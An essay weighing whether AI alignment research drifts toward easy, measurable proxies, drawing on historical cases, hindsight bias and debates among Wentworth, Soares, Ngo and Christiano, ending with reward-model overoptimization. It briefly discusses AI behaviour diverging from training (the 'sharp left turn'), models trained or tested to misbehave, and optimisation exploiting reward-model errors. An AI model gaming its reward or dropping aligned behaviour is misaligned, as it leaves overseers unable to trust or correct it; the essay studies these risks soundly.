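The mathematician George Pólya advised students who can't solve a problem to try an easier, related one. In *How to Solve It* (1945) he gives the example of finding the diagonal of a box. A stuck student can first find the diagonal of a rectangle. If the base of the box is 3 by 4, its diagonal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. That diagonal and the box's height, say 12, are the sides of another rectangle, whose diagonal is also the diagonal of the box, √(5² + 12²) = 13. The student has used both the result and the method of the easier problem.

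Pólya calls such an easier problem a "stepping stone", but warns that it takes time away from the original one, and that someone who keeps changing a problem's conditions can lose track of the original altogether. With equations, he recommends checking at each step that the new condition is equivalent to the old one. Scientists can rarely do this. Nobody can prove, for example, that curing a mouse is equivalent to curing a patient. Pólya says there is no infallible method for choosing a good easier problem, and offers only judgement and some helpful questions.

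The biologist Peter Medawar gave similar advice when he called research "the art of the soluble". Taylor quotes him in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* as writing, "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." He saw no shame in leaving some of the most important problems in biology for later. But Today in Science History also quotes him as saying that anyone who wants to make important discoveries must study important problems, so he wasn't recommending easy work for its own sake.

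Medawar's rule depends on what scientists think they can solve. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn explains where much of that belief comes from. Scientists in a field share a paradigm, a set of accepted achievements and tools, and use it to judge which problems must have a solution. Kuhn calls these problems puzzles. Finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace often isn't a puzzle, because it may have no solution. The paradigm can therefore "insulate the community" from socially important problems that can't be stated in its terms. Everyone in a field could follow Medawar's rule and still leave the same problem alone, because they all learned what is soluble from the same textbooks.

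Kuhn also sees a benefit in this. He says such problems can be a distraction, and that a field seems to progress quickly partly because its members stick to problems they should be able to solve if they are ingenious enough. The danger is greater for a field than for Pólya's student, who has both problems in mind and returns to the box as soon as the rectangle is done. In a field, one person can spend a whole career on rectangles and leave the box to others, and it's possible that nobody will work on it.

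A rule for when to move on might help. The heartbeat trial already had a boundary for harm, so its monitoring board didn't have to decide for the first time how much evidence was enough while looking at the deaths. But most of the successful cases had no such rule, and a strict one might have done damage. A funder who gave text prediction only twenty years to produce a model with general abilities would have ended the work well before GPT-2.

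It would have been better to apply the limit to the method than to the problem. After twenty years of counting words, it made sense to try another way of predicting text rather than stop predicting it. Under the same rule, chess programmers in the 1980s would have dropped minimax and kept working on chess, which is roughly what DeepMind did with AlphaZero thirty years later.

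## Hindsight and selection in the choice of historical cases

Anyone who argues from a case like flecainide or the fruit fly already knows its outcome, and probably heard of the case because of it. Knowing the outcome makes a failure look easier to foresee than it was, and it is hard to judge how common failure is after hearing mainly about the memorable cases.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

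Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) made hindsight bias a standard topic in psychology. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four read a false one.

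Students who had not read how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38 per cent, while the uninformed group gave it 21 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy patients. In every comparison, those who had read an outcome rated it more likely than those who had read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

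Some of that rise could be justified, since the result of a war is evidence about how strong the two sides were. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an outcome rated it 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

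Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Readers of the history of the heartbeat drugs can make the same mistake. John Hampton's small lorcainide trial, which had an excess of deaths on the drug, looks like a clear warning to anyone who knows that similar drugs later killed patients. A cardiologist who saw it in the mid-1980s would also have had to weigh the companies' much larger and more reassuring records.

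Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated it with 890 people and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists another failure from 2024, but its description is so similar to the 2025 study that the two may be the same experiment.

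Reviews of the wider research are a better guide, and they show that hindsight bias is real but modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.19. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At that rate, someone who would have given a proxy a 20 per cent chance of failing (odds of 1 to 4) would put the chance at 33 per cent (odds of 1 to 2) after learning that it had failed. That is a sizeable error, but it would not make a remote danger look certain.

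Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't seem to remove it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce the bias. This is a good reason to prefer documents written at the time, such as Raghuram Rajan's 2005 paper, to later recollections, such as Edward Lansdale's story about McNamara.

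### Cases that nobody retells

A bad selection of cases could mislead even someone with no hindsight bias. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, showed how this happens in business, where failed firms disappear and people learn from the survivors. Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn 5 million a year. Another 100 take large risks, and half of them earn 15 million while the other half lose 5 million and close. Both groups earn 5 million on average, but anyone who looks only at the firms still in business will find that the risk-takers earn three times as much as the cautious firms.

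In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) reports that Jerker Denrell gives his students the simpler example that all successful executives brush their teeth. Denrell's idea came from a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win over sceptics. Denrell thought that a founder would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

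Critics of alignment research probably have the opposite problem, a sample with too many failures. A lost war or a drug that kills patients leads to inquiries and books, but few people would read a book about a factory that measured its ball bearings correctly. Suppose organisations have relied on 1,000 proxies, and 200 of them (20 per cent) ended badly. If writers retell 10 per cent of the failures and 1 per cent of the rest, readers will hear about 20 failures and 8 other cases. Failures will then make up 71 per cent of the cases they know.

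A reader can also work backwards:

true odds of failure = odds among retold cases ÷ how many times likelier people are to retell a failure.

Of the eight cases from body counts to text prediction, four were diversions, three were stepping stones and one was mixed. Excluding the mixed case, the odds of a diversion are 4 to 3. If people are ten times as likely to retell a diversion as a stepping stone, the true odds are 4 to 30, so about 12 per cent of proxies are diversions. If they are ten times as likely to retell a stepping stone, the true odds are 40 to 3, or about 93 per cent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so these cases are almost useless for estimating how often proxies fail.

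Defenders of alignment research choose their cases too. They cite successes such as the fruit fly and text prediction, and seldom mention the animals and methods that produced little. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, the psychologist James McConnell trained flatworms and reported that untrained worms learned faster after eating trained ones. Other laboratories spent years on this but could not reliably reproduce the result. If only 100 of 1,000 convenient research subjects proved productive, and writers retold 40 per cent of the successes and 2 per cent of the rest, they would retell 40 successes and 18 other cases. Successes would then make up 69 per cent of the retold cases, although only 10 per cent of the subjects had succeeded.

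Selecting cases by their outcome also distorts lessons about causes. A critic who studies only failures will find that every failed proxy was convenient and plausible, but so were the proxies that worked. A defender may credit the success of text prediction to the engineers who kept trying for decades, but the programmers who kept improving minimax were persistent too. Comparing successes with failures, as the test of the six conditions does, avoids this mistake but doesn't make the cases representative.

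### The argument over failed theories

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar inference. Scientists once had successful theories about phlogiston, the ether and caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat, but now think none of them exists. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan wrote that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen that don't. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that today's successful theories are probably false as well, an argument known as the "pessimistic induction". Scientific realists answer with the "no-miracles argument" that today's theories could hardly predict so much so accurately unless they were at least roughly true.

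Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, object that both arguments leave out the base rate, the share of all candidate theories that are true. They compare a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill.

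The same arithmetic can reproduce Laudan's ratio. Suppose true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5 per cent of the time. If 1 of 121 past theories was true, it succeeded along with 6 of the 120 false ones. If half of today's candidate theories are true and the success rates are unchanged, about 95 per cent of the successful ones are true. So most successful theories today could be true even if most successful theories in the past were false.

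Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher, tried to replace Laudan's examples with random samples. In 2013 he searched four reference works for the word "theory" and drew 40 of the 124 results at random. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of these theories, or 27 per cent counting those still in dispute. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, he later drew 40 of 1,046 entries on things such as electrons and enzymes, and counted 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned and 5 as debated.

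The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) points out that, although Mizrahi sampled at random, three of the four works in his first study were guides to present-day science. Such books tend to leave out theories that scientists have dropped. The post adds that recent theories have had less time to run into contrary evidence. Laudan's examples, by contrast, are biased towards the distant past. Mizrahi cites Ludwig Fahrbach's finding that scientists abandoned all of them more than 100 years ago, in a period that produced only the first 5 per cent of all scientific work.

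Even a perfect sample of the past might not settle the question. Magnus and Callender compare sampling the past to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and then drawing only from the second. The draws are a guide to the first urn only if both urns hold the same mixture. Researchers now compare surrogates across many trials, which nobody had done for extra heartbeats. The failure rate of older markers may therefore overstate how often newer ones fail, and it could understate how often proxies fail in AI.

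Some philosophers deny that the no-miracles argument neglects base rates. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists defend only well-established theories, so the share of truth among all theories is irrelevant. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge wrongly assumes random sampling from a population. A critic of alignment research could likewise limit the comparison to similar proxies, such as those that people optimise hard and can't easily check. That is reasonable as long as the critic defines the group without looking at how its members turned out, since a group such as "proxies that people trusted too much" would contain only failures.

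Magnus and Callender would give up such "wholesale" arguments for "retail" ones about particular cases. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of experiments on atoms, not because anyone argued that most theories of that kind turn out to be true. For a proxy, the retail question is what connects it to its target and what might break the connection. This is often easier to settle than whether a theory is true, because a bad proxy in medicine, for example, may be exposed when patients die, while a true theory, as Magnus and Callender point out, shows no further symptoms of being true.

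### When a warning doesn't need a high failure rate

Critics can reply that they are giving a warning, and that a warning can be right even if failure is uncommon. The medical test supports them. Quarantining everyone who tests positive would inconvenience 50 healthy people in order to contain one infection, which may be well worth it. In general, a precaution is worth taking if

chance of failure × share of failures it prevents × cost of a failure > cost of the precaution.

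Suppose a precaution prevents half of all failures, and a failure does 100 times as much harm as taking the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of failure is above 2 per cent, so it is worth taking whether the true rate is 20 per cent or 71 per cent. If a failure does only four times as much harm, the chance has to be above 50 per cent, so the bias in the sample could change the decision.

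The monitoring board of the heartbeat trial was right to add a boundary for harm that it did not expect to need, because adding it had almost no downside. Waiting for evidence that each new HIV drug reduced deaths would have done far more harm, since patients would have died in the meantime. Anyone who wanted to wait needed evidence that viral load in particular was likely to mislead, not just a list of other markers that had misled doctors.

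The reply also fails if the mechanism is too general. People can game almost any measure, and every model leaves something out. A warning that applies equally to all proxies doesn't help researchers choose between them, just as a test that is positive for all 1,000 people doesn't help anyone decide whom to quarantine. The warning would also apply to the critic's own alternative. A precedent can show that a mechanism is real and how much damage it once did, but the critic still has to show that it is more likely to operate in the new case than in the alternatives.

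### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start with every proxy that a field adopted in a given period, such as every marker that drug regulators accepted in the 1990s, regardless of what happened to it later. Researchers would search documents from the time for specific warnings, and decide beforehand what counts as a failure and how many years to wait for one. The people scoring outcomes should not know which proxies had attracted warnings, and those judging whether an old document contains a real warning should not know the outcome.

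The results for 200 proxies might look like this, with invented numbers.

| | Failed | Did not fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had given a warning | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Nobody had | 24 | 136 | 15% |

The warnings in this example are informative, since a proxy that attracted a warning was more than twice as likely to fail as one that didn't. Still, most warnings were false alarms, and most failures came without a warning. Someone who collects stories about ignored warnings would find only the 16 cases in the first cell.

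A real test could not be fully blind, because any cardiologist would recognise flecainide from a description. Some warnings also go unpublished, as Hampton's did for more than a decade. To call a proxy a diversion, researchers would have to estimate what the field would have achieved without it.

Drug regulation comes closest to having the necessary data. Accelerated approvals have dates and compulsory follow-up trials, and some go before public advisory committees whose members' objections are on record. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff selected cancer approvals by date and studied which ones led to a confirmed benefit. A further study could add the objections that experts raised before each approval and test whether they predicted which drugs would fail to show a confirmed benefit.

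Economists have records of banking crises in many countries, as well as dated forecasts, which let them test one warning sign across the whole postwar period. They have no similar list of the simplified models they adopted and what became of each. Psychologists have registers like FORRT's, which link published findings to later attempts to repeat them. But researchers choose which findings to repeat and may prefer famous or doubtful ones, so the failure rate in a register could differ considerably from the rate for psychology as a whole.

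## The argument that alignment research repeats the pattern

Critics of alignment research seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from several of them, it has four premises:

1. A field that faces an easy, measurable problem and a hard, central one tends to drift towards the easy one.
2. Under some conditions this drift is costly.
3. Most alignment research is on the easier problem.
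4. Alignment meets those conditions.

Therefore, present work will probably leave the central problem unsolved.

The neglected genes are good evidence that fields drift, and the stroke drugs show that drifting can be costly. Most of the dispute is about the other two premises, and someone can find both of them likely without quite reaching the conclusion. Suppose a reader gives a 70 per cent chance that most alignment research is on the easier problem, and a 60 per cent chance that, if so, alignment also meets the conditions for a costly drift. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Say the central problem has an 80 per cent chance of remaining unsolved if both are true, and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. The overall chance is then

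0.42 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.51,

which barely counts as "probably". It is still an alarming number if nobody can reverse the failure.

### Wentworth's account of how the field drifted

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, asserts that streetlighting has mostly won in alignment research. He takes this as given, says that convincing people who disagree is not a goal of the post, and links to other posts for the argument. The only precedent he gives is the joke about the drunk. The post's main contribution is to explain how a field could end up streetlighting.

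In his example, two newcomers each spend a few months on a problem. Alice looks for a way to make an AI system report what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Alice correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob has some small results, so he stays.

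If people give up on hard problems more often than on easier ones, a field can shift toward the easier ones even if nobody prefers easy work. Suppose 100 researchers start out evenly split between a hard problem and an easier one. Each year, half of those on the hard problem and a tenth of those on the easier one give up, and newcomers replace them, again evenly split. After three years about 72 are working on the easier problem, and in the long run about 83 are. Wentworth points out that the same thing would happen if the easier problem were the right one to work on, so we can't conclude from this mechanism that the field has chosen badly.

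He therefore adds a second mechanism, which he calls "flinching away". Carol is working on Alice's problem when she wonders whether anyone could solve it without relying on the sensors. She sees no way to start, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, perhaps that the easier version is a useful step, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. According to Wentworth, if someone argues her out of one justification, she will have another.

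A theory that treats every defence as an excuse is hard to test. When users of the forum LessWrong reviewed the post a year later, one reviewer dismissed it as "armchair psychologizing". One commenter, though, offered the right kind of evidence, albeit hearsay, claiming to have heard admissions like the drunk's. The commenter wrote that five years earlier, people had said more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they would work on something else.

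Wentworth blames recruitment and wants people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. But someone replying on behalf of MATS, a training programme he mentions, said that only about a fifth of its recent participants were undergraduates.

### Soares on the hard bits

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first alignment research groups, supplied much of the argument that Wentworth leaves out. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) reviews various research proposals and explains why he thinks they neglect one problem, which he calls the "sharp left turn". In this scenario, an AI system's abilities at some point start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on, but its good behaviour doesn't carry over in the same way, and many of the methods that had kept it aligned stop working.

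Evolution is the usual example. The sex drive very effectively led our ancestors to have children. After people became clever enough to invent condoms, the drive remained but led to children less reliably.

Soares applies this to Alice's problem. A developer might train an extra component to report what an AI system knows. Soares expects the component to fail just as the system's abilities begin to go beyond its training, which is when people would need it most. A defender of this research replied that Soares's objection was in effect that researchers might not solve the problem. The defender also found Soares's reasons for pessimism too vague to engage with, but conceded that Soares could fairly say the same about the hopes for a solution.

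In the preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he is pessimistic in large part because almost nobody seems to be working on the challenges he considers central, not because the problem is extraordinarily difficult. His case therefore depends heavily on the premise that most research is on the easier problem, which in turn depends on his view of which problem is central. If abilities and good behaviour grow gradually together, much of the work that he says misses the hard bit might address it.

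### Ngo's history of the field

Richard Ngo, who worked on alignment at DeepMind and then OpenAI, began publishing a history of the field in August 2026. In the first part, he describes a shift from treating alignment as a deep scientific problem to improving existing systems step by step. In the second part, *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) says that this work also made AI more capable, and that alignment researchers did a great deal of it.

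Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some researchers justified it as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't check. Ngo writes that, "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". Instead, the method helped to produce ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method, has since argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo thinks an earlier result reported by OpenAI counts against this. Its raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

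This charge is more serious than Wentworth's. If Ngo is right, the easier work both diverted effort from the harder problem and left less time to solve it. His account relies partly on his own memories of people and meetings, but he also criticises himself, recalling that he used to avoid even considering that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might not mean what he said about safety.

Ngo prefers agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. He calls it the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. One commenter on his history, who had come up with the main result of a paper Ngo praises, called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but saw little connection between it and the AI systems companies are building now.

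### Whether anyone argues from historical cases

Wentworth, Soares and Ngo do not rely on precedents like the heartbeat drugs or the body counts. Wentworth uses his joke and three invented researchers to make his case, and Soares argues from how he expects advanced AI to behave. Ngo comes closest to using precedents, with two examples from the theory of machine learning.

The first concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Until recently, Ngo writes, almost all the theory covered cases where the system can keep a table with an entry for every situation it might meet. Theorists could prove things about such tables, but a system that plays Go or writes software faces too many possible situations to list. The second concerns statistical learning theory, which for decades concentrated on models with few adjustable numbers relative to the amount of data. Those results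 explain little about neural networks, which can have enough adjustable numbers to memorise their data. Ngo suspects that theorists again preferred what they could prove, but admits that he doesn't know the history well enough to be confident.

These are real examples of the streetlight effect, and they are awkward for critics who favour theory, because the people who looked where it was easiest were theorists tempted by the prospect of a proof. A field could move all its researchers from experiments to mathematics and still have the same problem.

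Defenders have historical cases of their own. A commenter on Wentworth's post quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2017 that inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Ngo can answer with Newton and Darwin, whose theories turned out to apply far more widely than anyone had checked, but both sides picked cases that had turned out well for them.

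### When a few good researchers are enough

Leo Gao, who compared alignment research to the early language models, also replied to Wentworth that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao was disputing the step from "most alignment research" to "unsolved", not the premises. Thomas Kwa, a researcher who had criticised the post when it came out, repeated Gao's point in his review a year later and said that Wentworth was holding alignment to a very high standard.

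The number of researchers working on the right problem matters more than their share of the field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) cites an estimate that about 300 people were working full-time on technical AI safety. If nine in ten were working on the wrong problem, 30 would remain. That might be plenty for a problem like understanding the nematode worm in the 1960s, when a small laboratory could spend twenty years on it, but it would be very few for a problem with a deadline.

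Wentworth answered that he was less worried about the amount of poor work than about which work the field admires and imitates. Gao replied that many AI researchers had not admired GPT-2 at first either, and suggested that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, might be at a similar stage.

Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability. He considers it closer to what a healthy field would look like, and wrote that it could plausibly handle the core problems if researchers had about ten times as long as they seem to have. He thus concedes that one of the best-known kinds of research on present AI systems is heading in roughly the right direction, and his main objection is that it will take too long.

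*Nobody's on the ball* accepts the critics' conclusion but rejects their diagnosis. It says that alignment is not on track because people won't be able to supervise systems much more capable than they are, but that this is a solvable machine-learning problem researchers can study experimentally as models improve. On this view, the field needs many more people doing ambitious experiments, and moving researchers to pure theory would make things worse.

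### Tractability and the disagreement over what is central

Kwa mainly objects that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. The drunk followed the same rule when he looked under the lamp first.

Kwa also doubts that anyone knows which problem is central. The lists of core problems that Wentworth relies on all differ, and Christiano has published 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, so most people must be wrong about it. A researcher who persists with a hard problem may spend ten years on one that doesn't matter, or on an approach that can't work. Kwa guesses that this kind of stubbornness has done about as much harm in alignment as streetlighting.

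Wentworth answers with a test that doesn't require agreement on a single central problem. He asks whether a piece of work is general enough to stay relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem, since that will bring many changes nobody can predict yet. He thinks prosaic alignment as a category fails this test. But the test is much easier to apply in hindsight, because a researcher who can't predict the changes will have trouble predicting which work will stay relevant.

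Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another critic, gave a better answer in the same discussion. He granted that working on whatever is tractable may be a good way for a young science to proceed, and he even expected the alignment researchers of 2024 to solve the real problems this way eventually. But he objected that alignment has a "cruel deadline" and that the solution requires understanding things about minds that nobody has thought of yet. If so, the field could run out of time even if its approach is sensible.

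Another reviewer found Wentworth's account of flinching insightful but thought that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the main problem directly. This view fits the history of the worm and the fly. It also makes premise 3 harder to establish, because a researcher who never mentions the central problem may still be helping to solve it.

### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

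Christiano made the original case for prosaic alignment in 2016, when language models could barely write a paragraph. He thought there was a better than 10 per cent chance that people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, where AGI means AI that can match people across most tasks. In that case, he argued, researchers already knew roughly what the system would look like. If they couldn't do useful work on aligning it yet, they would be in trouble when it arrived, because building it would not teach them much about how to align it.

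He also answered the objection that too many details were unknown. Suppose there are four possible designs for AGI, with probabilities of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent, and that each needs a completely different approach to alignment. An hour spent on the likeliest design has an even chance of being useful. Learning the right design in advance would therefore make that hour at most twice as valuable on average. In general,

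greatest gain from knowing the design = 1 ÷ probability of the likeliest design.

Waiting is a poor strategy if it only doubles the value of later work and uses up half the available time. Christiano added that alignment work matters most if AGI comes soon, which is also when AGI is most likely to resemble present systems.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that nobody could ever solve a problem. He would also have welcomed strong evidence that alignment was infeasible, because it might persuade developers to take another route or governments to coordinate.

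In 2016 Christiano was recommending a hard problem in a familiar setting. He wrote that the known approaches were so undeveloped that researchers would need good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. Ngo blames some of the later confusion on the name "prosaic AI alignment". Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but people can also read the name as a prosaic way of aligning AI. Critics can accept everything Christiano wrote in 2016 and still object to what people now do under that name.

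Ngo, one of those critics, thinks Christiano's main assumption has proved correct. He writes that AI systems have come much closer to general intelligence without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He also credits Christiano with predicting that progress would be far more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. Gradual progress makes it much more likely that research on present systems will be relevant to later ones.

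Ngo objects that Christiano treated a deeper understanding of intelligence as an alternative to prosaic alignment, which researchers would use to build a different kind of AI from scratch. Researchers could instead use a deeper theory to align AGI that companies build with ordinary methods. Ngo now hopes that agent foundations will provide that theory, though no one has yet shown that it can.

### Using easier systems to align harder ones

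Many defenders also reply that researchers don't have to solve the hardest problem themselves. They can align an AI system that is good enough to do research, and that system can help them align its successors. If this works, solving the easier problem helps to solve the harder one, so it hardly matters that most people are working on the easier one.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that an assistant able to speed up alignment research could also speed up AGI development. Since an aligned AGI is probably much harder to build than an unaligned one, it would be surprising if the assistant helped more with alignment.

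Suppose that alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace and that dangerous systems are eight years away. Without AI assistants, researchers will have done 80 per cent of the work by then. If assistants triple the pace of both alignment work and AI development, dangerous systems will arrive in 2.7 years and researchers will still have done 80 per cent. If assistants triple the pace of AI development but only double that of alignment work, researchers will have done 53 per cent. They will finish in time only if assistants speed up alignment work at least 1.25 times as much as AI development.

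The essay allows that an assistant could do good even if it helped AI development more than it helped alignment, depending on which parts of alignment are difficult. For example, it might solve one step that people would never have solved, however long they worked. Defenders can add that companies will use AI to develop AI in any case, so alignment researchers who refuse to use it would fall further behind.

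Ngo includes building automated alignment researchers in a list of current strategies that he thinks repeat past mistakes. The list is quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to his history. He expects such work to speed up AI development more than its supporters think. Automated researchers may also drift towards easy problems, as people do. One commenter on Wentworth's post, who wants to build software for alignment researchers, expected AI models to be much better at prosaic work than at the core problems unless somebody deliberately directed them. AI systems have since proved famous theorems, but a computer can check a proof, and nobody has a comparable way to check a claim to have solved alignment.

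### What would settle whether most research is on the easier problem

Both sides rely mostly on impressions. One commenter on Wentworth's post had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing something tractable and comfortable. Another said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the big problem, and judged that about 90 per cent were doing work that looked good for solving it. The second commenter suspected that researchers outside their circle did worse, so both could be right about the people they had met.

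A survey of published work would be better. Before seeing any papers, critics and defenders would each write down what they consider the central problems and what would count as work on them. Judges from both sides would then assess the same 200 alignment papers, drawn at random from a single year. If the critics' judges decided that 180 papers missed the central problems and the defenders' judges decided that 40 did, they would mainly be disagreeing about what is central, and assessing more papers wouldn't resolve that. If both sides put the number at around 120, the premise would be true of published research. The survey would still miss people who work for years on a hard problem without publishing.

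Researchers could also apply Wentworth's test of generality to the past by checking which alignment methods proposed in, say, 2022 still work on today's much more capable models. Methods that survived several large jumps in ability would be good candidates for stepping stones, although they could still fail at a sharp left turn. If hardly any survived, Wentworth's complaint would look much stronger.

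Critics also have to show that people could have made progress on the harder problem. Wentworth says that physicists tend to see where to start on it, citing those he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of its organisers, was flattered but called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly. He believes that theory is neglected and may be crucial, but that if it succeeds, it will be by engaging with ordinary, prosaic work. Someone else asked whether anything had come of the meeting six months later. Judges from both sides could ask the same question after five years. If the physicists' ideas had led nowhere by then, the researchers who chose easier problems may have been right that they could do nothing yet about the harder one.

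## How alignment's own measures and test systems compare with the historical cases

John Wentworth's charge of streetlighting covers most alignment research, but the historical failures involved particular proxies, so it is fairer to compare them with particular proxies in alignment. Developers train language models to raise the score of a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. They test how models behave using safety benchmarks and staged scenarios that tempt the models to misbehave. Researchers also study models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for limits on AI.

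The table shows how these four score on the six conditions that might separate stepping stones from diversions. Some of the scores are open to dispute, as with the historical cases.

| Proxy | Known mechanism | Target observed | No gaming | Omissions studied | Errors survivable | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | yes | partly | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Safety benchmarks and behaviour tests | partly | partly | no | yes | partly | no |
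| Models trained to misbehave | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Perplexity as a limit | no | partly | no | yes | partly | partly |

### Training on a prediction of what people prefer

A reward model gives every answer a score. Developers fit the scores to people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the formula

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

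If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. The reward model learns from a limited number of choices, so it also gives high scores to some answers that people wouldn't like.

To measure how much harm this does, researchers need to know what people would think of each answer, and repeatedly asking them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against one of these proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

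The simplest way to optimise is to have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy model likes best. As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, roughly following

gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*).

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy model. With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, the gold score is 0.64 when the proxy model picks the best of 4 answers, 1.00 for the best of 100, and only 0.66 for the best of 60,000, while the proxy model's own score keeps rising.

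The fall must have come from errors other than ordinary noise that the search found, such as inflated scores for unusual answers that the proxy model had never learned to judge. If the proxy score were the gold score plus normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a better answer on average, as it did for the basketball players.

Later work shows that the problem is not confined to this setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard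 deviation *σ*, and

greatest possible gain ≈ *σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(*pM*)).

*K* is the square of the distance *d*, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Optimising beyond the point where *K* equals ln(*pM*) gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. The square-root pattern closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which this time used a gold model with 70 billion parameters.

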